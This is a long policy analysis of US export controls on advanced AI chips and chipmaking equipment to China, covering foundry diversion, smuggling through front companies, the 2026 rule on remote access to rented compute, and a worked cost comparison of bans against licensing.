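The regulator also has to recognise that a job is a training run. Ansari describes programs, called classifiers, that used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, they would mislabel 500 of every 10,000 jobs. Those results come from cooperative cloud settings, and Ansari found no systematic test against users who disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which appeared two months later, presents a classifier designed to resist evasion. Its reported performance makes a limit on training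 runs more plausible, but if the rule permits small or harmless runs, the regulator also has to know how large the run is or what the model is learning to do.

A government that cannot tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones can still forbid all of them, but it would then stop much more than it wants to. The last resort in *The Closing Window*, switching everything off, would stop the dangerous run along with every other use of the chips. It would also end the income from running existing models, so states would find it much harder to accept.

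### The objection that prevention can replace detection

Someone who favours cutting off a whole country from AI compute can reply that the premise about penalties is irrelevant. Punishment is one way to enforce a rule, but a government that makes it impossible to break the rule doesn't need to catch violators.

Shavell's analysis supports this. He distinguishes between intervening before an act, punishing the act, and punishing the harm that follows. People who pollute a reservoir are hard to identify, so the threat of a fine won't deter them much, and posting police all around the water would be expensive. A fence is cheaper and doesn't require anyone to know who the polluters are. On this view, poor visibility is a reason to restrict access early, nearly the opposite of what the visibility-first argument recommends. Refusing to ship AI chips to a country likewise restricts access without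 requiring anyone to know who would misuse them.

But Shavell also explains when fences are a bad idea. If officials don't know whether a person carrying a gun will threaten anybody with it, it may be better to punish those who do than to stop everyone from carrying guns. Ignorance can therefore be a reason for prevention or against it. A state that can't identify offenders afterwards has a reason to prevent the act, but if it also can't predict who will offend, it has to impose the prevention on everybody. A government that denies chips to a whole country has both problems, and it accepts that hospitals and weather forecasters will lose chips too. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how bad the harm would be. Sastry and colleagues think controls imposed in advance are justified where no offender could compensate for the damage, as with catastrophes and threats to national security.

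The objection also works only if the fence holds. Cheng argues that structure and fiat usually fail when either is used alone. Structural rules reduce the offenders to a determined minority, whom prosecutors still have to find and punish. For AI chips, that minority is the smugglers. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the compute smuggled into China is nearly six times the 50,000 chips in the example above. Prevention at the point of sale spares BIS from investigating every potential user in China, but BIS still has to find the resellers.

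### How would a government know that its ban works?

Even if a blunt measure works, a government that sees very little may be unable to tell. This is a better reply to the objection than pointing out that people get around such measures.

Suppose a government bans exports of AI chips to one country. Exports there fall from 100,000 a year to zero, while exports to three of the country's neighbours rise by 80,000. The neighbours may be building data centres, or most of the chips may be going on to the banned country. The export records would be the same either way, so the government can only tell which is happening by learning where the 80,000 chips are or who is using them.

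American officials have had roughly this problem. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said the agency could benefit from more information about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). In January 2024, fifteen months after the first chip controls, Senators Romney and Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to assess how effective the controls were. Their *Letter to GAO on Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) followed a recommendation from a congressional commission on China. Members of Congress were still looking for an answer in 2026. A House bill would require a public report, based on data, within 360 days, according to Congress.wiki's summary, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*. The summary also notes that a public account of where the controls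 fail would be useful to the people evading them.

Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review compute controls at least once a year and check whether they are achieving their goals. A regulator who finds that most diverted chips pass through one country can tighten the rules there. Without knowing the route, the regulator may burden honest buyers elsewhere or abandon a ban that was working.

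I would be easy to exaggerate this reply, however.

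## Denying chips to a whole country: what it must know and what it has achieved

The American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China is the natural case to examine, because BIS has maintained it for four years while knowing little about who uses chips in China or what they compute. A government can judge such a ban partly from total chip sales and production, without tracing individual chips. Nvidia reports its sales in China, and analysts can estimate what Chinese factories produce and compare both figures with what American companies buy.

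### Three facts about a shipment

An exporter first has to look at the chip's specification. BIS scores chips by "total processing performance", which is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip is working on. The multiplication stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list a 16-bit speed of 312 for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, so its score is

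312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100 scores just above the main threshold of 4,800, and the H100 scores nearly 16,000. Some slower chips also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise wire many of them together.

The exporter then checks the destination. A chip above the threshold needs a licence to go to China or any other country under an American arms embargo. Finally, the exporter must find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If the destination or the headquarters is in China, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial, unless the chip is one of the few for which BIS has relaxed this policy.

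Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "extremely challenging" to make a chip above the thresholds without any of these, so in practice the rule covers almost every advanced chip that a Chinese company might want to buy.

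The chip's specification is on a public data sheet, the destination is on the shipping documents, and the parent company is usually in a corporate register. BIS doesn't need to have a list of Chinese laboratories, work out which of them help the army, or know how many chips China already has.

BIS needs little information to deny chips to a whole country because there are few sellers. TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A Chinese buyer whom Nvidia turns away can try AMD, but AMD has to follow the same rule and uses the same foundry. If fifty companies in twenty countries made comparable chips, BIS would have to persuade or watch all of them, and one that refused could supply the whole Chinese market. The existing sellers are also easy to punish because they have a lot of revenue to lose.

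### Changes since October 2022

The original October 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but kept most or all of the processing speed. BIS found that chips like these were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed condition, added the test for performance per unit of chip area, and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

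Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, which froze orders from Chinese companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia announced that it would get the licences.

All this was a contest over what a chip can do, which BIS could follow from specification sheets. BIS also had to understand which features matter for training, and it got that wrong in 2022. But knowing where every chip in China was would not have helped it see that the H800 was a good training chip.

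As of December 2026, Nvidia may not sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. H200 sales there have been open to case-by-case approval since January, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chip in China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. In November, BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries and to large amounts of compute rented to Chinese companies.

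Congress is about to put part of this into law. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. When the three measures entered the defence bill in July, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

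Two of these bills mostly extend denial, while the Chip Security Act is meant to increase visibility. Their supporters evidently think that denial alone lets too much through. On the same day, Huang told Scott's committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

### Machines and memory

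China could get around a ban on chips by making its own, so the United States and its allies also restrict its access to chipmaking machines. The most important is ASML's lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. China cannot buy the best models, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines.

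SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is therefore stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of chip technology, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100. Worse equipment also ruins more chips. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's reported yield, the share of chips that work, below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC at the same generation. SMIC would have to make more than 180 chips to get as many working ones as TSMC gets from 100.

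Banning the best lithography machines requires even less knowledge than banning chips. ASML is essentially the only seller, and only a small number of factories could use the machines. They are enormous and depend on ASML's engineers for installation and repair, so the company has a good idea of where each one is. Moving one in secret would be much harder than smuggling a server in a van, and running it for years without ASML's help would also be difficult. Because each machine helps make a very large number of chips, BIS can have the same effect on compute by checking far fewer sales.

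But this is true only of machines that nobody in China may have. Chinese factories also make ordinary chips for cars and washing machines, and the United States has let them buy a lot of equipment for that. For much of this equipment, whether a sale needs a licence depends on use, specifically on whether the factory makes advanced chips.

BIS has had trouble with that question. In October 2022 it set the threshold for memory factories at an "18-nanometre half-pitch", a measure of how closely a chip's features are spaced. In December 2024 it replaced this with a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, taken from an industry roadmap. A few weeks later it found that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that factories' real products at this generation were less dense, so the rule did not cover some of the factories it was meant to restrict. BIS had known where the factories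 were but not enough about what they produced to set the right threshold, and it lowered the figure to 0.20.

The MATCH Act would remove much of this difficulty by making the rule broader. According to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), it would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion machines, the better kind of deep ultraviolet machine. Officials would then only need to know where a machine was going, but factories making harmless chips would lose access too.

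Memory is another good place to intervene. An AI chip is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, and only three companies make the advanced kinds in quantity. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Huawei could have made as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. (A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The manufacturer then packages one or more dies with memory to make a complete chip.)

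### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Chip denial has failed most clearly at the foundry, where BIS might have expected to have the best information. The rules forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for Huawei. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC nevertheless made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, and that these went to shell companies. McGuire puts the number at nearly three million in 2023 and 2024. The known part of the route ran through Sophgo, a Chinese firm that was officially the customer. Investigators took a Huawei chip apart and found that its die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it complied with the rules.

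The amount of compute involved is large. Blablová and Rahman give the 910B a 16-bit speed of 376 trillion operations per second, against 989 for the H100. If all of two million dies had worked and Huawei had found memory for them, they would have supplied as much compute as

2,000,000 × 376 ÷ 989 ≈ 760,000 H100s.

Huawei could also pair the dies to make a million of its faster 910C chips, five times the number of AI chips that the US Commerce Department expected China to produce in 2025. A foundry forbidden to supply Huawei may therefore have been Huawei's main source of dies for a while.

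In its foundry rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives several reasons why TSMC might not have known that a chip exceeded the performance threshold. It is hard to tell from a design file how fast the finished chip will be, and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. In 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches in its circuits. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the threshold, and a customer could order dies below the limit and have another company package them together.

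BIS responded by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre or newer technology is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption in three ways. First, the chip's designer can be a company that the government has vetted, such as the 33 on its initial list, or, for a limited time, a company from a trusted country whose details the foundry reports to BIS. Second, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Third, an approved packaging company can do this instead. The transistor limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

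A foundry can count transistors without trusting the customer. The rule defines the approximate number as the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. Suppose a new customer orders a die of 300 square millimetres in a process that fits 90 million per square millimetre. That makes

300 × 90 million = 27 billion transistors,

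which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package make 54 billion, well over it. This is why somebody reliable has to do the packaging or confirm what went into it.

The presumption works around BIS's lack of visibility. BIS could not find the shell companies, so it made unknown designers prove that they were harmless or that their chips were small. This also gives BIS new information, including quarterly reports from the foundry on designers the foundry has not fully vetted. The burden falls on honest newcomers, who may have to disclose their business or accept a smaller chip. The presumption also depends on enforcement. McGuire writes that the Biden-era restrictions on shell companies were not being fully enforced and that the rule of November 2026 reimposed them. The new rule closes some loopholes in the presumption for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips.

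The check on the buyer's parent company has a similar weakness. McGuire describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American investigators are examining its dealings with Nvidia. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS had tightened the rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers, a newly incorporated Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Huang testified that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

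Even an accurate register can leave a gap. Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, can buy AI chips without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

### New chips and old ones

Denial stops new supply but doesn't affect the chips Chinese companies already have, which may keep working for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was aware of this when it wrote the rules. When companies complained of too little notice, BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile supercomputer parts. Buyers did get a second chance to stock up, because the H800 remained legal until October 2023.

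How much an existing stock matters depends on what its owner wants to do. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's compute on the day of a perfect ban, makes no chips of its own and loses none. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured recently, the country's share after one year is

10% ÷ 2.6 ≈ 3.8%.

It is 1.5% after two years and 0.6% after three. No one has interfered with the chips already in the country, but the country can no longer compete with laboratories that have kept buying new ones.

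The same stock still does everything it could do on the first day. Epoch AI's estimates put roughly 2 million H100e in China. At their rated peak, these chips could together finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (2,000,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

In practice the chips belong to many companies, and nobody could combine them like this. But a single company with a fortieth of them would have 50,000 H100s, enough to finish such a run in about twelve days. If the danger is a fixed capability, such as helping to design a weapon, a ban that begins after the country has enough chips comes too late. The ban may also matter less each year as algorithms improve.

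Denying chips to a whole country is therefore much better suited to staying ahead of a rival than to preventing that rival from getting a particular model. The American government has given both aims as reasons for the controls.

### What has happened to China's compute

Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, a seventh of the American share. The controls should affect this figure more directly than any other, but it doesn't measure their effect, because American cloud companies would have bought vast numbers of chips anyway. McGuire notes that these companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes the gap mainly to the shortage of chips in China. According to McGuire, China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, which suggests that Chinese companies once bought much more relative to everyone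 else.

For the first few years, US controls lowered the quality of the chips China could buy but hardly stopped it from buying them. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Chinese developers still preferred these to domestic chips. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

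Domestic production remains small. McGuire's middle estimate for 2025 is 400,000 of Huawei's 910C, against 4.5 million Nvidia chips, of which four-fifths belong to the Blackwell generation. Using the speeds that Blablová and Rahman list for the 910C, the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and the H100, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is

(400,000 × 752) ÷ (3,600,000 × 2,250 + 900,000 × 989) ≈ 3.3%.

McGuire estimates slightly under 3% and expects about 1% in 2027. If Huawei made twice as many chips, the share would be about 5% in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Real performance may be worse than these speeds suggest, since researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100.

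These forecasts rest on both companies' published plans, and McGuire uses them to argue for keeping the controls. But Huawei had no reason to make itself look weak, and its plan showed chips for 2026 with less processing power than the 910C. McGuire suggests that Huawei may have been struggling to make good chips in China, and that most or all of its earlier chips may contain dies from TSMC. If so, the 2025 figures for "domestic" output partly reflect the failure at the foundry, and China's own factories produced even less than they seemed to.

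Chinese companies themselves complain about the shortage. DeepSeek has said repeatedly that access to compute is its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training, which makes sense only if good training chips are scarce.

### Three months behind

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these numbers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity, with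 the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier.

The lag of three months, or half a year, doesn't measure how much the controls have delayed Chinese developers, because nobody knows where those developers would be without the controls. They might be level, or ahead, or still three months behind for reasons unrelated to chips. Raschka's comparison shows that a lag can have other causes. Although nobody has denied Amazon chips, its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was six months behind.

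A rough calculation shows how loosely models follow compute. McGuire says that the compute for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. On that trend, a developer three months behind would be using about 1.4 times less compute than the leader, because 4.2 to the power of ¼ is 1.43. If Chinese developers instead had seven times less, they would be

log 7 ÷ log 4.2 ≈ 1.36 years

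behind, or about sixteen months. The observed gap is far smaller. One explanation is that national totals say little about individual laboratories. American compute also serves advertising, cloud customers and hundreds of millions of chatbot users, whereas a Chinese laboratory can put a large part of what it has into one model. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad and bought smuggled ones, so they are less short of compute than the 10% suggests. And they can learn from others' published methods, or train on the answers that a rival's model gives, both of which save compute.

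The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released. And compute affects how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how good its best model is. A country with an equally good model but a seventh of the chips can run about a seventh as many copies of it, whether to answer customers or do research. A shortage that hardly shows up on a benchmark could therefore greatly reduce how much work AI does in the Chinese economy or army.

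So the length of the lag is weak evidence for or against the controls. The figures on chips are better evidence, because a ban on chips affects those figures first.

### Does denial make China self-sufficient?

McGuire thinks Huawei's small share of output shows that the controls are holding China back. In McGuire's view, compute is the only important input in which America has a clear lead, since China equals or surpasses it in data, talent and electricity. Selling China better chips would give up that lead. McGuire calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 at the earliest.

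Critics say that denial gives China the strongest possible reason to do without American chips. CSIS argues that the controls can delay China's AI development but not decisively block it, and that Beijing has used them to justify heavy investment in domestic chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls. By May 2025, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, its share had fallen to 50%. Huang wants to sell chips to China, so he is not a disinterested source, but a rule that removes the best foreign product will help local producers. A Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may never switch back to American ones.

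Part of the disagreement is about what China would have done without the chip controls. Its 2017 national AI plan had already listed hardware as a weakness, five years before the controls, and the state was already investing. Beijing has also kept out some American chips that Washington was willing to sell, including the H20. McGuire considers this a negotiating tactic. It could equally be a way to guarantee customers for Huawei, in which case selling China more chips would not have kept it dependent for long.

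The critics' argument is strongest against a ban on chips alone, because such a ban leaves Chinese companies with only domestic suppliers to buy from. But those suppliers need chipmaking machines and memory, and the United States and its allies are withholding the best of both. Huawei has had plenty of demand since 2022 but has struggled to make enough good chips. Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency therefore depends mostly on how soon China can build its own lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that Chinese hardware would stay at least one generation behind unless the controls eroded or China solved several hard technical problems in record time. If they are right, denial has increased China's demand for its own chips much faster than its ability to make them.

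## Telling users apart: third-country licences and rented compute

A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough good chips, and does not want to wait for Huawei, can rent them in another country. Until last month it could do so legally on almost any scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this in two ways. The first is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any non-American company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The second covers data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, and it works only if somebody can tell users apart.

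### Why renting stayed open

Export law mostly covers the movement of things, so a seller may need a licence to send a chip, a program or a technical drawing abroad. A customer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Johor receives only the results of a calculation. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. It treated software in much the same way, allowing foreigners to use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it.

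Few people in 2009 would have considered a rented server a strategic asset, but by the time AI developers were renting tens of thousands of chips, the 2009 opinion had become a large exception to the ban on sales to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers whom the chip controls were meant to stop. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that data centres in South-East Asia could lawfully serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the new rule.

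The checks behind country-wide denial could not have caught a Chinese company renting compute abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys H100s for a data centre in Johor and keeps every chip there. No chips have been diverted, but a company in Beijing could still be renting all of the data centre's capacity.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If a new Moonshot model is three months behind the frontier at release, it will be nine months behind just before a successor arrives six months later, or fifteen months behind if the successor takes a year. The actual delay will probably be shorter, because the forecast comes from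 a company with an interest in the outcome and the new rule doesn't cut off access entirely.

### Five countries that need a licence

The rule describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS can't follow each chip after delivery to single out the few buyers it worries will send chips on to China, so it now requires a licence for all non-American buyers in these countries. The countries' own governments have had trouble tracking chips too. On November 13, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Indonesian officials who searched a subsidiary of Megaspeed found server racks with the chips missing.

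Even so, the choice of countries depends on some visibility. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster, and the new rule formally repeals most of it. BIS could name five countries instead of the whole world only because it had some idea of where chips were being diverted. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) criticises BIS for not publishing that evidence country by country. Without it, an outsider can't judge whether Brazil, say, belongs on the list. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, which will probably be necessary if smugglers change their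 routes.

A licence requirement is also less severe than a ban. It covers broad groups of buyers, but BIS decides who gets the chips when it reviews their applications, and to do that it needs to know something about each buyer.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent get their exemption in return for reports on the sales, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with chips and have the sales reported afterwards, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. BIS gets a regular record of a large part of the trade without having to decide on each sale. It also has more power over these companies than over foreign ones, because American courts can reach their managers and most of their assets.

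But knowing that an operator is headquartered in the United States doesn't help BIS identify its tenants. The largest uncertain cluster in ChinaTalk's estimates of rented compute involved Oracle, an American company, and ByteDance. If the rule had covered only destinations, Chinese customers could have moved to American clouds. American operators abroad are therefore exempt only from the five-country licence and still have to comply with the other half of the rule.

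The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules for the whole country. That threat may lead other governments to look harder for evasion. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending these goods on to China and would scrutinise companies more closely, "especially data centers". Thai officials can visit a Thai data centre and request its records much more easily than BIS can.

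### How much compute is "significant"

The second half applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that BIS also uses for single chips, added up over all the chips concerned. An H100 has a 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s.

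The 758 H100s would fill about 95 servers of eight chips each, and the chips would have cost about $26 million at their launch price. About 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to reach the threshold. At their rated peak, 758 H100s would need more than two years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below what a frontier developer uses.

There is a good reason to set it so low, since a customer can divide its work among several providers. Tang and Tran report that members of their working group thought a sensitive job could be split across roughly ten clusters, in which case the threshold would have to be about ten times lower than the size of run that officials care about. To put together 50,000 H100s without any provider reaching the BIS threshold, a developer would need at least

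50,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 66 providers,

and would then have to make chips in 66 places work on one model. A developer content with 7,000 H100s would need only ten. If exchanging data between the sites cost no time, these could finish a 10²⁶ run in

10²⁶ ÷ (7,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 7.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or 83 days.

In practice it would take much longer. The rule deals with the simplest version of this trick by counting "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that an operator has networked to share work and data as one. A customer who uses ten unconnected companies is harder to deal with, because the rule does not create an office to add up the companies' bills.

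### What an operator has to find out

A data-centre company in Thailand that bought 5,000 H100s and rented them to twenty customers would have to find out where each customer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered to know whether it needed a licence. A customer registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands that belongs to a firm in Shenzhen. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on this, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

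The operator then has to add up the compute going to companies with such parents. It also has to ask whether any customer is renting for someone else, since the rule covers indirect access. A small Thai cloud company that takes 1,000 of the chips and sublets them to Beijing would put the operator over the threshold.

The answers can change even if no chip moves. If a Chinese company buys one of the Singaporean customers, the service may need a licence from then on. Morrison Foerster note that the duty applies even to an operator who was not party to the original export. Buying a server assembled abroad does not avoid it either. American export rules often exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but this control has no such exemption.

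The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model, so an operator relying on this exemption also needs to know what the chips are used for. It can ask ByteDance and put the answer in the contract, but it would have trouble checking the answer.

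The chip seller has a lighter duty. It needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre serving Chinese customers on this scale. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. A distributor that never asks about tenants therefore takes a risk, although BIS would have to show that the distributor had reason to ask.

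Despite these checks, the rule does not distinguish very well between dangerous and harmless users. It separates them by the location of the parent company, the amount of compute and, for recommenders, the purpose. A Chinese carmaker designing a driving assistant on 1,000 rented H100s needs a licence just as a weapons laboratory would. BIS reviews applications case by case and may well approve the carmaker, but nobody has to consider what the customer would do with the compute until that review.

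### How BIS could check

BIS will learn most easily about the operators that apply for a licence. Those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the start of the rule, until February 17, 2027, to get one if they want to continue. The operators that matter most are those that don't apply, either because they don't know who their customers are or because they know and don't want to tell BIS.

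The two halves of the rule reinforce each other. Any non-American company that wants more advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia must now apply for a licence, so BIS will get its name and address and can ask about its tenants. In a country where ordinary buyers need no licence, such as Japan, BIS has no comparable list of new data centres and would have to rely on exporters, the local government or the press.

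Once BIS knows of a data centre, the operator's accounts are probably the best evidence. An inspector could compare the bills with the number of chips in the building. If an operator has 5,000 chips and its declared customers account for 3,000, it has to explain what the other 2,000 are doing. The inspector could then follow the payments, since a front company with no other business needs someone else to fund it.

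None of this exposes a well-run front company with plausible owners and its own bank account. Tang and Tran mention reports of Chinese-linked customers who hid their identities behind intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions. Banks and tax inspectors are used to tracing who is behind a chain of companies, but the work is slow even for them.

BIS also has limited power over an operator abroad that refuses to cooperate. It can threaten to stop future deliveries, which should worry anyone who wants the next generation of chips, but it can't repossess the old ones. BIS may also be unenthusiastic about the rule, because it has to implement it but didn't design it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National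 Security Council.

BIS had already tried customer checks on a smaller scale. In January 2026, when it opened H200 sales in China to case-by-case review, it required the final recipient to run "rigorous" checks against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Tang and Tran say applicants must also disclose who is likely to use the chips remotely. They doubt that anyone can verify such statements inside China, where American officials have little leverage. A data centre in Thailand or Singapore is a much better place to try, because the governments there have said they want to help.

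The rule controls chips sent to overseas data centres, so it largely doesn't cover renting chips located in the United States. Tang and Tran describe chips on American soil as the harder legal problem. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export-control authority to cloud services.

### A hundred buyers, five of them fronts

An example with invented numbers shows what BIS gains and loses by using blunt controls. Suppose that 100 companies in one country each want to buy 1,000 AI chips. Ninety-five are honest, and the other five are fronts that will give a forbidden customer the chips or access to them.

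A ban keeps all 5,000 chips from the fronts but also refuses 95,000 chips to honest buyers. Free sale refuses no honest buyer but lets the fronts get their 5,000 chips. If BIS instead reviews each buyer with imperfect information, it might recognise three of the five fronts and mistake 19 of the 95 honest companies for fronts. With better information, such as reliable ownership records and a visit to each site, it might recognise four fronts and wrongly refuse only five honest companies.

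| Policy (invented numbers) | Chips wrongly refused | Chips wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 95,000 | 0 |
| Licence review, poor information | 19,000 | 2,000 |
| Licence review, better information | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Free sale | 0 | 5,000 |

Because fronts are rare, most of the buyers that BIS refuses are innocent. With poor information it refuses 22 buyers, three of which are fronts. With better information it refuses nine, four of which are fronts.

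Which policy is best depends on how much worse it is to arm a front than to disappoint an honest buyer. Let *w* be the harm from one wrongly approved chip, measured in wrongly refused chips. Counting in thousands of chips, the total harm is

- 95 for the ban,
- 19 + 2*w* for the review with poor information,
- 5 + *w* for the review with better information,
- 5*w* for free sale.

If *w* is 3, free sale does less harm (15) than the poorly informed review (25). If *w* is 50, the ban does less harm (95) than that review (119). The poorly informed review does less harm than either policy only when *w* is between about 6 and 38, while the better-informed review does so whenever *w* is between 1.25 and 90. A government that is unsure how dangerous the chips are therefore has far more to gain from licensing if it is well informed. If it is poorly enough informed, it may do better to choose free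 sale or a ban.

So a ban imposed in ignorance can be reasonable. Someone who thinks each diverted chip does as much harm as refusing 50 honest orders should prefer a ban to a careless review. But the same person would switch to licensing if the review improved, because 90,000 more chips would then reach honest buyers while 1,000 would reach a front company.

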